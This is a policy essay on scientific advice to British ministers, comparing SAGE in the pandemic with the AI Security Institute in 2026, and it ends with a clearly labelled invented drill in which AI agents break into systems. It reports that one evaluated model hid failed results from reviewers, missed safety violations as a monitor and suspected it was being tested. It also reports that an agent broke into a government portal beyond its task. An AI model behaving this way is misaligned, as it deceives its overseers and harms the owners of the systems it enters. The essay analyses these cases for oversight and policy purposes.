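| Adviser's objection | These measures are unlikely to stop infections from growing |
| Minister's reasons | A national lockdown would damage jobs and education in places where infections are low |
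| Review | 6 October, or earlier if hospital admissions double |

At the rate SAGE feared, infections would have quadrupled by the review date. Johnson would then have had to renew or change his decision in public, six days before the public actually learned what SAGE had advised. He might well have made the same decision, but Parliament could have questioned him about his reasons while there was still time to change course.

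The comparison with spending fails in one important respect. An accounting officer needs a direction because the officer would otherwise be responsible for what the department is about to do. A chief scientific adviser does not run anything, and ministers who reject scientific advice are often declining to act, so there may be nobody to direct. The decision may also belong to the whole cabinet, and HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) warns that ministers should not use directions to get around collective decisions. Grant and Blick's proposal would be more simply described as a published objection with a reply from the prime minister.

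It is also harder to say when the procedure should start. The four spending tests are fairly clear, but SAGE often sets out options without recommending one, which leaves ministers with no recommendation to overrule. If only a recommendation could trigger a direction, advisers would have a reason to make more recommendations, and so to take on value judgements that belong to ministers. A narrower trigger would avoid this by letting the adviser object only when ministers choose a measure that the evidence suggests will not achieve their stated aim. This would cover September 2020 if Johnson's aim was to stop infections from growing, but not a case where a minister openly accepts more infections to keep schools open.

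A procedure that covered only scientific advice would make every departure from SAGE look like misconduct, even when ministers had good economic reasons, so the government should publish the economic advice in the same document. Harra's letter suggests that the tone need not be hostile. The proposal would not have helped with two of the worst episodes of 2020. In early March ministers were mostly following SAGE's advice. They did not consult SAGE before Eat Out to Help Out, so there was no advice to overrule. Requiring every major decision to state which advisers the minister had consulted, and on what question, would have revealed that omission with little extra work.

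### What an overruled adviser can do

Without any such procedure, advisers have to decide for themselves how far to take a disagreement. Much depends on whether the minister has overruled them or misrepresented them. A minister who has understood the advice and chosen otherwise has done nothing improper, and ministers will soon stop confiding in an adviser who campaigns against every such decision. But a minister or official who attributes to scientists something they did not say, as De Bernardinis did, is misleading people, and the scientists should correct it. Most advisory bodies already accept this. A 2015 OECD study, as Piotrowski reported for the news site SciDev.Net, found that they usually stay silent about policy and intervene only when someone misinterprets their advice.

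An adviser who disagrees with a decision gives up the least by objecting in writing. This makes the adviser state exactly what is wrong with the decision, gives the minister a last chance to reconsider, and leaves evidence for a later inquiry. But ministers can file the letter and forget it. Advisers may also start writing letters mainly to protect themselves, and a minister who receives one every week will stop reading them.

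Publishing the disagreement puts pressure on a minister, but advisers can face serious consequences for it. In 2009 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the government's advisory council on drugs after Nutt publicly criticised the decision to put cannabis in a stricter legal category against the council's advice. Several council members resigned in protest. Civil servants such as Vallance and Whitty have less freedom to speak than outside academics like Nutt. Anyone who speaks publicly in a crisis may also face the kind of abuse that SAGE's members did.

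Michie, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19*, think that the chief advisers were much too quiet. They list occasions when Vallance and Whitty did not publicly correct or criticise ministers, including when Johnson visited a hospital without a mask and when ministers suggested after the summer of 2021 that Britain had left the pandemic behind. Two of the four authors had taken part in official or unofficial advisory work, so they were hardly neutral. But their minimum demand, which Ball has also made on his own, is only that advisers state openly when a policy diverges from the scientific advice. They point to the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes independent economic forecasts while the chancellor still decides on taxes and spending. Because publishing forecasts is their job, its staff do not need courage to publish an unwelcome one.

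Resignation attracts the most attention, but an adviser can do it only once. It also removes an expert in the middle of an emergency, perhaps the one who understood the problem best, and the minister may choose a more agreeable replacement. Jeremy Farrar, an infectious disease specialist who left SAGE in the autumn of 2021, asked whether staying on might "mean being complicit in the outcomes of bad decisions". Staying need not make an adviser complicit if the adviser still gets a fair hearing and can influence the next decision. The case for leaving is much stronger when ministers keep misrepresenting the advice and forbid any correction, because the adviser's presence then helps them mislead the public.

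## How do AI safety institutes advise political leaders today?

The specialists who advise the British prime minister on AI are government staff, unlike Jeremy Farrar, who could criticise ministers freely after leaving SAGE because he did not work for them. In July 2026 the government announced that the specialists' institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI), would move into the prime minister's office. On 29 November its directors sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter about the growing risks of AI. The next day he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and No 10 published it in full.

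### What the institute told the prime minister

Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Byrne's transcript of the hearing contains the two passages of the letter Burnham read out. Self's Politics.co.uk article, *Burnham* (2026), and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), quote other passages. The quoted passages contain findings and forecasts, but no recommendations.

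| Type of statement | What the directors told Burnham | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | AI companies are using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this is speeding up development | Mostly data from the companies |
| Finding | Current safety techniques have significant limitations, and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems | Partly the institute's own tests |
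| Forecast | On the current course, AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them | The directors' judgement, which they call highly uncertain |
| Forecast | Clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may appear only once it is under way | The directors' judgement |

There is considerable evidence that AI development is accelerating. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, reports that for each day an OpenAI researcher works, the AI agents they direct now do nearly six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. At Anthropic, AI led 26% of research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used internal data to estimate that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

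These figures measure different things. Six days of work by agents will not bring six times the progress if much of the work is routine or produces nothing useful. METR's estimate is more relevant to a prime minister because it concerns how fast the models are improving, regardless of how much work goes into them.

AISI can measure some of this itself. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Task length grows almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five months.

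The directors' concern about oversight also has some experimental support. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, describes AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which hid failed results from reviewers. When Astra reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. This rose to 51% when it was also shown a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor, and people cannot read everything they do. If companies rely on AI to check AI, missing a fifth of known violations is a serious weakness. In 85% of runs, Astra also suspected that it was being tested, so its behaviour in the tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

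The statement about safety techniques means that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for stronger models, which is different from evidence that they will fail. Calling a technique "adequate" also involves a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Faisal quotes another passage in which the directors ask whether the techniques can "ensure the safety of more capable systems", a much stricter standard that few technologies could meet.

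On the day No 10 published the letter, the AI Security Institute also published a longer explanation for the public. Its *Technical primer* says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Burnham's two extracts included the directors' uncertainty but not the possibility of a slowdown.

### How likely is "could"?

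Burnham presented one sentence as the institute's conclusion. In it, the directors say they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", which would have "potentially significant consequences for harm".

It is hard to infer a probability from this sentence. "We believe" suggests that the directors think the outcome more likely than not, but "could" is compatible with almost any chance above zero. "Highly uncertain" describes their confidence without giving an estimate. One minister could reasonably read the sentence as a 5% chance and another as 60%. The directors used none of the terms on the probability yardstick that British intelligence analysts use.

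The sentence also has no date and no test of whether capabilities have outpaced control. The harm is only "potentially" significant, which adds another unknown probability. If AI causes no disaster by 2030, nobody could tell from this sentence whether the directors were wrong.

The directors may not have had a number they could defend. There is no record of similar transitions, and a figure such as 35% might have seemed more precise than their knowledge allowed. But they could have given a wide range, or at least said whether they thought the outcome was more likely than not. If they disagreed with each other or with their staff, Burnham would have wanted to know that too.

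How much the vagueness matters depends on how probable a risk must be to justify action, and that threshold is lower for minor precautions than for drastic ones. Burnham proposed that developers report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. The burden of these measures is small compared with the harm of losing control of an advanced AI system, so even a reading of 5% might justify them. Stopping the development of more capable models would be far more disruptive, and a prime minister considering that would need a better estimate.

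The directors were more helpful about whether to wait. They wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". Ministers often want to postpone a decision until the evidence improves, but the directors' warning implies that it might improve too late. SAGE had a similar problem in March 2020, when its figures on infections were already several days old.

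This argument needs some care, because if signs of acceleration are a reason to act and their absence is no reason to relax, no evidence could persuade a minister to hold back. The directors could avoid this by naming early signs that would make them less worried, such as companies delegating more research to AI for several months without their models improving any faster.

### What Burnham told MPs

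Burnham handled the letter's caveats well. He read out "highly uncertain" twice, once about whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement and once about whether its capabilities could outpace control. His listeners could hear how unsure his advisers were, whereas Tony Blair's government had left similar warnings out of its 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons.

He then added his own interpretation. The first passage ended with a definition of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI without people. Burnham told the committee that this "has come a lot closer in recent months". According to Byrne's transcript, he said this after he had finished quoting, but The Straits Times attributed the remark to AISI's letter. The Reuters report therefore presented a politician's interpretation as the judgement of a technical institute. The companies' figures make the interpretation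 reasonable, and the mistake was easy to make because Burnham moved from quotation to comment mid-answer.

His prepared statement was stronger. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he said that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", which implies a threshold beyond which events become hard to reverse. The directors had made a similar but less definite claim, that a sharp acceleration might be under way before anyone could be sure of it. Elsewhere on the same page, the Office was more cautious, saying that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves few people or none.

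The policy that followed was political, and Burnham mostly presented it that way. He wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and the use of AI for good. "Humans must always retain control" is a statement about how people should live with AI, which no laboratory test could establish. Burnham was therefore clearer about this than the ministers of 2020, who had claimed to follow the science. But he also told MPs that his intervention "has come from the AI Security Institute", as well as from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. This again left it unclear how much the advisers had decided.

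The letter was probably not what changed Burnham's mind. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and on Saturday 28 November he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The letter arrived on Sunday and he announced his principles on Monday. He told the committee that he had taken "considerable advice" beforehand, most of which the public has not seen. A leader can properly ask advisers to put their views in writing before a big announcement, but a letter that arrives at that stage also helps to justify a decision. Freedman's warning about Iraq, that people rarely examine advice closely when it suits them, applies here too.

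### Who decided that AI enabled the November attack?

At the same hearing, four days after the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham said that the attack's speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools. Investigators were still at work. The Prime Minister's Office repeated the claim without saying who had made the technical judgement. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, would be an obvious candidate, but Burnham cited it only for a statistic about attacks in general.

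Journalists reported his statement with varying certainty. Self wrote that Burnham had "confirmed" the use of AI tools, but later in the same article wrote that the attack's speed and nature "indicated" it. The Straits Times reported "evidence" that AI had assisted the attackers, and Woollacott called it an "AI-fuelled attack". The prime minister caused some of this confusion by using both "indicated" and "confirming" in one answer.

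Speed alone is fairly weak evidence that an attack involved AI, since criminals have long used ordinary software to automate attacks. Suppose that half of all attacks like this one involve AI, and that 80% of those move this fast, compared with 40% of the rest. The speed then raises the chance that AI was involved from 50% to about 67%. An analyst could fairly call AI involvement "likely", but not confirmed. The "nature" of the attack may be much stronger evidence, for example if investigators found code with clear signs of AI authorship, but Burnham did not explain what he meant by it.

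The NCSC's statistic helps only a little. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This suggests a real change, but he did not give the numbers, which could be as small as seven reports in November and six in the previous six months. Organisations may also have become more likely to suspect AI as it appeared more often in the news. The statistic also does not show whether AI was used in a particular attack.

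Britain handled a similar question more clearly after the Salisbury poisoning in 2018. Scientists at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory, identified the poison as Novichok, a military nerve agent. Ministers combined this with intelligence and blamed Russia. When Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, suggested that the laboratory had said definitively that the poison came from Russia, its chief executive said publicly that his scientists had not verified the precise source. Anyone could then see which part of the accusation came from the laboratory and which from ministers.

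Burnham could have done the same by naming the technical body and saying how confident it was, or he could have waited. He had ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and a review of cyber defences across government, and both made sense whether or not the attackers had used AI. The claim helped his argument for an international agreement by giving a recent British example of a danger that can sound distant. A prime minister with that interest should be especially careful to let investigators speak first.

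### Inside the prime minister's office

AISI began close to political power. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces it to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI spent its first years in the science department. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced on 24 July that responsibility for AISI would move to the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines No 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office.

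The same office houses an AI Taskforce, which directs the government's overall AI strategy and leads on getting the public sector to adopt AI. Its remit is to "transform public services and unlock growth and prosperity". Its chair is Patrick Vallance, now Lord Vallance, who was Government Chief Scientific Adviser during COVID-19 and later science minister. He had no responsibility for policy as chief scientific adviser, but he now reports directly to the prime minister and his job is to help the government's AI strategy succeed.

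Jade Leung, who helped to set up AISI, was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she gave up these full-time posts for personal reasons to become vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

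There is a good case for such close links. SAGE's modellers neglected lockdowns partly because they misjudged what ministers would consider, and a specialist who works beside the prime minister can find out by asking. Someone with Leung's two posts can warn the taskforce early if a plan depends on a safeguard that AISI has already broken. The institute's letter reached the prime minister within a day, and he acted on it at once.

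But an office that wants people to use AI has a reason to prefer reassuring advice about it. Before the BSE crisis, Britain's agriculture ministry similarly both supported farmers and oversaw food safety. The Food Standards Agency, which later took over food safety, can publish its advice without a minister's permission. AISI's directors, by contrast, work in the office that directs AI strategy, and their letter became public because Burnham asked them to publish it.

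The November letter is some evidence that the institute has kept its independence. Four months after the move was announced, its directors gave the prime minister a stark warning about a technology that his government was eager to spread. The letter became public in a day, whereas SAGE's advice on a circuit breaker had taken three weeks. But Burnham wanted to talk about AI risk that week. A harder test will come when the institute concludes that a system the taskforce wants in hospitals or benefit offices is unsafe. A standing right to publish its advice, with exceptions for security, would protect the institute's independence better than the goodwill of one prime minister.

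The institute has tried to keep out of policy. When it published its first report on trends in AI in December 2025, the government said the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", in a release reprinted by DIGIT. Keeping out will be harder now that No 10 has promised that AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Technical staff are well placed to specify how to test a model, but a standard also sets how much risk is tolerable, which is a decision for governments. If AISI later checks companies against standards it helped to write, it may also be slow to notice faults in those standards.

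In a September 2026 letter published by UK Parliament, a select committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to reply to a request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. This may just be poor administration, but AISI can get a letter to the prime minister on a Sunday, so it should also be able to find time for the MPs who hold him to account.

On 30 November, Burnham also announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. In 2020 ministers had nothing that brought scientific and economic evidence together, and a committee of senior ministers could do this for AI. Its stated purpose is "to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely", so it will have to weigh growth against risk, which is a proper job for elected politicians. The announcement did not mention whether AISI's directors would attend. If they do not, ministers may hear about the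 institute's findings mostly from people whose main task is to promote AI.

### Access depends on the companies

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, whereas SAGE, though it sometimes had poor data, did not need a company's permission to study the virus. The developer's agreement proved useful in April 2026, when the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a strong ability to carry out cyberattacks. The institute noted that the model did better with more computing power, but that testers had given it explicit instructions and access to the systems it attacked. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that ministers then wrote to businesses across the country in their own names, urging boards to make cyber security a priority.

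In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, the Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised this in the Commons with Burnham, who acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security". That month, a select committee chair asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. Ministers had no legal power to demand the model, and on 30 November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help in evaluating their models.

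Relying on companies' goodwill for access to models can affect an institute's advice in ways that are hard to see. The institute may worry that publishing a damaging result will lose it access to the next model, and might soften its wording without being asked. Companies may also be most reluctant to share the models that a government most needs to examine, so the models AISI has tested could make the untested ones seem safer than they are. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

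Companies have reasons to cooperate with AISI. Its specialists can find weaknesses that a company has missed, and a developer that refuses testing may look as if it has something to hide. These incentives have worked much of the time, as the tests of Mythos and Astra show. They are weakest for the subject of the November letter, the use of AI to build AI. Companies do this inside their own laboratories, often with unreleased models, so the institute has to rely heavily on what they choose to disclose.

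AI companies have unusual influence because they supply much of the evidence, control access to the models and speak to the prime minister directly. At the hearing, the MP Liam Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene. Companies that ask for intervention against their apparent interest deserve to be heard, but established developers may also benefit from rules that smaller rivals find expensive. Advisers who leave government for lobbying jobs add to the difficulty. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee chair raised concerns that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role.

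Burnham's third principle would help with some of this. He suggested to MPs that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs" to watch AI research as it happens. They would see far more than testers who receive a finished model. But they would be of limited use to ministers if the company could remove them or delete the most informative parts of their reports.

### The American centre and the European panel

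The United States founded an AI Safety Institute soon after Britain and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency within the Department of Commerce. Like AISI, it was set up to test models under voluntary agreements with companies and has no regulatory role. Its 2025 remit covered national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but also included defending American companies against foreign regulation the department considered burdensome. The centre is further from the head of government than AISI, but its department also has an interest in promoting the industry.

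The Trump administration directed the centre to evaluate Chinese AI models. The centre's report, published in autumn 2025, found that models from the company DeepSeek were generally less capable than leading American models and much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But the tests compared only certain models on certain tasks. They cannot settle whether a country should depend on foreign technology, because that also involves trade policy and relations with other countries.

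The European Union has given its advisers a more formal role. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts, chosen by the European Commission for their knowledge and their independence from AI developers. If the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a *qualified alert*, which must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. It can also send one if it thinks a model meets the legal conditions for "systemic risk", which bring stricter duties for the developer.

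The Commission then decides how to respond. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, and ask the company to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. Under the Act's timetable, it has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the panel needs information from a company for its work, it can also ask the Commission to obtain it. AISI had no equivalent power when it reportedly could not get Anthropic's latest model.

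A qualified alert resembles the published objection that Grant and Blick wanted for British science advisers, except that it comes before the decision. The experts put their reasons in writing and the Commission remains responsible for the response, so neither can easily shift responsibility to the other. However, the panel's members are outside experts without a large testing laboratory like AISI's, and the Commission, which selects them, may decline to act. Voters also have much less direct control over the Commission than over a British prime minister. Still, the panel can issue an alert without waiting for a political leader to ask for advice.

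## How should an institute frame its advice during an AI incident?

SAGE had about two months between its first meeting on COVID-19 and the first lockdown. If AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision, began breaking into computer systems across Britain, ministers might need advice from AISI within hours. The institute would still have to separate facts from value judgements, but it would depend on a company for much of its evidence.

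### How an AI incident differs from a pandemic

A virus usually takes days to pass from one person to the next, while software can attack many organisations at once. On 30 November 2026 the American cyber security agency, CISA, issued an alert about attackers who use AI agents. Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026) reports that CISA thinks agents let attackers hit more targets and try more ways in, but have not changed their techniques. The Cabinet Office warned in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that an incident involving agents "could play out quicker and wider" than those governments normally prepare for. Ministers do have one advantage over their predecessors in 2020, because someone can switch off a computer service.

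An institute may not hear about an incident in time to advise on it. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

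OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. But if it had been doing serious damage, ministers could not have acted for almost three months. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken too long. In March 2020, a lag of about a week was enough to mislead SAGE badly.

An AI incident may also involve an adversary, such as a hostile state or a criminal gang. Unlike a virus, an adversary can change its behaviour in response to public statements. In 2025 the American research organisation RAND ran four exercises in which players advised the US president on a huge cyberattack, and then learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China,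 terrorists or a rogue AI. Advisers may therefore have to explain what an attack is doing before anyone knows who is behind it.

When an incident might be an attack, secrecy matters more, and that makes advisers harder to find. SAGE could call on hundreds of university scientists, but many players in RAND's exercises noted that AI specialists mostly work for private companies. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that British security clearance can also keep out experts who have not lived in the country for long. An institute might have to choose between an independent expert who cannot see the evidence and a cleared one who used to work for the company under investigation.

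### What governments have planned and rehearsed

In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government was taking "the first steps" towards a response to serious incidents with AI agents (Narayan, 2026). Narayan promised a specialist capability for major incidents and said the government was developing its plans with AISI, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Ministers were also considering how organisations could report near misses under a cyber security bill then before the House of Lords.

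The statement did not explain who would commission advice from AISI in an emergency, how quickly AISI would have to reply or who could order a service to stop. These gaps are understandable in an early plan, but ministers may not have long to fill them. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the next day that Narayan thought an attack like the Australian one was "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain. In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

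The United States has published more detail. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is voluntary, recommends that developers score the severity of incidents, run drills, build ways to stop agents quickly and notify the government. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the operator's limits. A break-in by an agent would not count if a criminal had secretly planted the instructions. The distinction is sensible for engineers, but a minister might have to act before anyone knew whether the agent had been instructed.

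China's February 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Sellers (2026) reports in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that G7 finance ministers approved exercises on AI attacks against banks in October 2026.

The most relevant exercises for an institute took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe, AISI and the Canadian institute Mila developed them, and 15 to 20 senior officials at each session played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an imaginary AI model that the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, anyone could download a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so ministers could no longer deal with the problem through one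 company.

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. The officials preferred independent technical advice, which serves AISI's interests because it provides such advice, and AISI helped to develop the exercises. But the players in RAND's American exercises also wanted better analysis and a detailed plan before a crisis.

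There is little else to draw on. The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, reported from an international meeting in Athens that AI incidents are discovered too late and that the capacity to respond exists only on paper. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for such emergencies and notes that very little research covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

### An invented incident

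The incident and figures in this example are invented. Clerkwell is a service whose AI agents answer email, book appointments and pay invoices for 40,000 British businesses and many public bodies. At 6.10 on a Tuesday morning, a council's security team notices that agents meant to sort its email are using stolen passwords to enter a supplier's system. The team calls the NCSC, which has had two similar reports overnight. By 7am the NCSC has alerted AISI and the Cabinet Office.

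Officials' first draft of the question is "How dangerous is this, and what should we do?" AISI could answer only by guessing what ministers want to protect, much as SAGE did in early 2020. An AISI duty official calls back, and within ten minutes they agree on a better question. Ministers are most worried about hospitals and are considering three options: monitoring the agents, disconnecting public bodies from Clerkwell, or asking the provider to suspend the whole service. AISI sends this note at 9am.

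> *Question.* You asked how likely the agents are to enter hospital systems by 9am tomorrow, and how far each of three options would reduce that chance.
>
> *Findings.* Since about 2am, agents on Clerkwell have used stolen passwords to enter 14 organisations, including three councils. The councils' records confirm their three cases, and we have the provider's records for the other 11. The provider says nobody instructed the agents to do this, but we have not been able to check.
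>
> *Probability.* If nothing changes, the agents are unlikely (25% to 35%) to enter any hospital's systems by 9am tomorrow.
>
> *Confidence.* Our confidence is low because the provider's logs are missing for about a third of the agents. The provider expects to send them by 6pm, and they could move our estimate below 10% or above 60%.
>
> *Dissent.* One of our five analysts puts the chance at about 60%, because one of the councils shares a login system with a hospital. The other four expect the hospital's second security check to stop the agents. The hospital will tell us by 10.30am whether that check is switched on.
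>
> *Options.* Monitoring would leave the chance at 25% to 35%. Disconnecting public bodies by 11am would make it highly unlikely (10% to 20%), since agents could still get in through hospitals' private suppliers. Suspending the service by 11am would leave a remote chance (5% or less), unless agents are already running elsewhere. Waiting for the full logs before disconnecting or suspending would lose about half the benefit. We have not assessed disconnecting only hospitals and their suppliers, because we have no list of the suppliers.
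>
> *Limits.* We cannot judge who, if anyone, is directing the agents, how much harm they would do inside a hospital, what each option would cost, or whether each is lawful.
>
> *Interests.* A colleague who worked for the provider until last year helped us read the logs but took no part in the estimate.
>
> *Next report.* We will report again at 1pm, or immediately if the agents enter a company that supplies hospitals, in which case we would raise our estimate to "likely".

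The note fits on one page, and by 9am the next day anyone can check whether the event it describes has happened. The range matters more than usual here because the yardstick's word for it is "unlikely", which a busy minister could read as a reason to relax. Yet a three in ten chance of an intruder in a hospital might well be a reason to act.

AISI also tells ministers whether they have time to wait for more information. The missing logs will not arrive until 6pm, when disconnection would achieve only half as much, but the hospital will answer in time to affect the decision.

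### A worse version of the same advice

An equally competent team in a hurry might have sent this instead:

> Rogue AI is out of control on Clerkwell and could reach hospitals within hours. The situation is highly uncertain. The provider has confirmed there was no malicious involvement. Our experts agree that the evidence supports suspending the service immediately. We will keep ministers updated.

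A minister who read this shorter version would know much less about the incident and would find it harder to disagree, even though nothing in it is an obvious lie. The phrase "out of control" is a particular problem because policymakers have no shared understanding of what losing control of an AI system means in practice, as Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out.

| Wording | What is wrong with it | Correction |
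|---|---|---|
| "Rogue AI is out of control" | Could mean anything from a software fault to an AI that resists shutdown | Describe what the agents did: they used stolen passwords to enter 14 organisations |
| "could reach hospitals within hours" | Fits any probability, and "reach" might mean only an attempt | Give 25% to 35% for entering at least one hospital's systems by 9am tomorrow |
| "highly uncertain" | Gives no reason and no idea whether waiting would help | Explain that logs are missing, when they will arrive and how far they could move the estimate |
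| "The provider has confirmed" | Turns an interested party's claim into a fact | Attribute the claim to the provider and add that nobody has checked it |
| "Our experts agree" | Hides the analyst who thinks the chance is twice as high | Give that analyst's estimate, the reason for it and when the hospital can settle the question |
| "the evidence supports immediate suspension" | Weighs patients' safety against 40,000 businesses without telling ministers | Show how far each option would reduce the chance |
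| "We will keep ministers updated" | Leaves ministers unable to plan their next decision | Promise a report at 1pm |

The sentence about suspension would do the most damage because it would let ministers present the decision as AISI's, even though AISI knows nothing about the harm suspension would cause.

### What else ministers need to know

COBR meets at 9.30am. Ministers have AISI's note, but they also need answers that AISI cannot give.

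| Adviser | Question | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | What would each option cost? | About £15 million a day to disconnect public bodies, and £120 million a day to suspend the service |
| Government lawyers | Can ministers order it? | They can disconnect their own departments and instruct hospitals in England. They can only ask councils and the provider |
| Health service managers | Can hospitals manage without Clerkwell? | Yes, on paper for two days, but about 3,000 appointments a day would run late |
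| NCSC | Is an attacker directing the agents? | No sign of one so far, with low confidence |

The lawyers' answer about the provider reflects a real gap in ministers' powers over AI companies, so to "seek suspension" means phoning the company, which may refuse.

Ministers can now compare the options by taking one figure from each of AISI's ranges, such as a 30% chance of an intrusion with monitoring, 15% with disconnection and 3% with suspension. Over one day, disconnection reduces the chance by 15 percentage points and costs £15 million, so it is worth the cost if ministers think an intrusion would do more than £100 million of harm. Suspension reduces the chance by another 12 points for another £105 million, which is worth it only if the harm would exceed £875 million.

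If the dissenting analyst is right that the chance is 60%, and each option still reduces it by the same proportion, these thresholds fall to £50 million and about £440 million. A minister who values the harm at £500 million would disconnect public bodies on the majority's estimate but seek suspension on the dissenter's, so the disagreement belongs in the note. No sum of money fully captures harm to patients, but the calculation helps ministers see what they are disagreeing about. They can also disconnect public bodies now and decide on suspension when the hospital replies.

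### The decision and the public statement

Ministers agree at 9.50am. A Cabinet Office official fills in the record during the meeting, and AISI's representative checks the line that summarises its advice.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Disconnect government departments and hospitals in England by 11am. Ask councils to do the same. Ask the provider to prepare for suspension |
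| Who decided | The health secretary for hospitals, and other ministers for their own departments, at a meeting chaired by the prime minister |
| Technical advice | An intrusion is unlikely (25% to 35%, low confidence). One analyst of five estimates 60% |
| Reasons | The chance of an intrusion is too high when hospitals can manage without the service for two days |
| Options rejected | Monitoring alone, because it would not reduce the risk. Suspension for now, because of the cost to businesses |
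| Review | Suspension at 10.30am, everything else at 1pm. The disconnection ends at 9am tomorrow unless ministers renew it |

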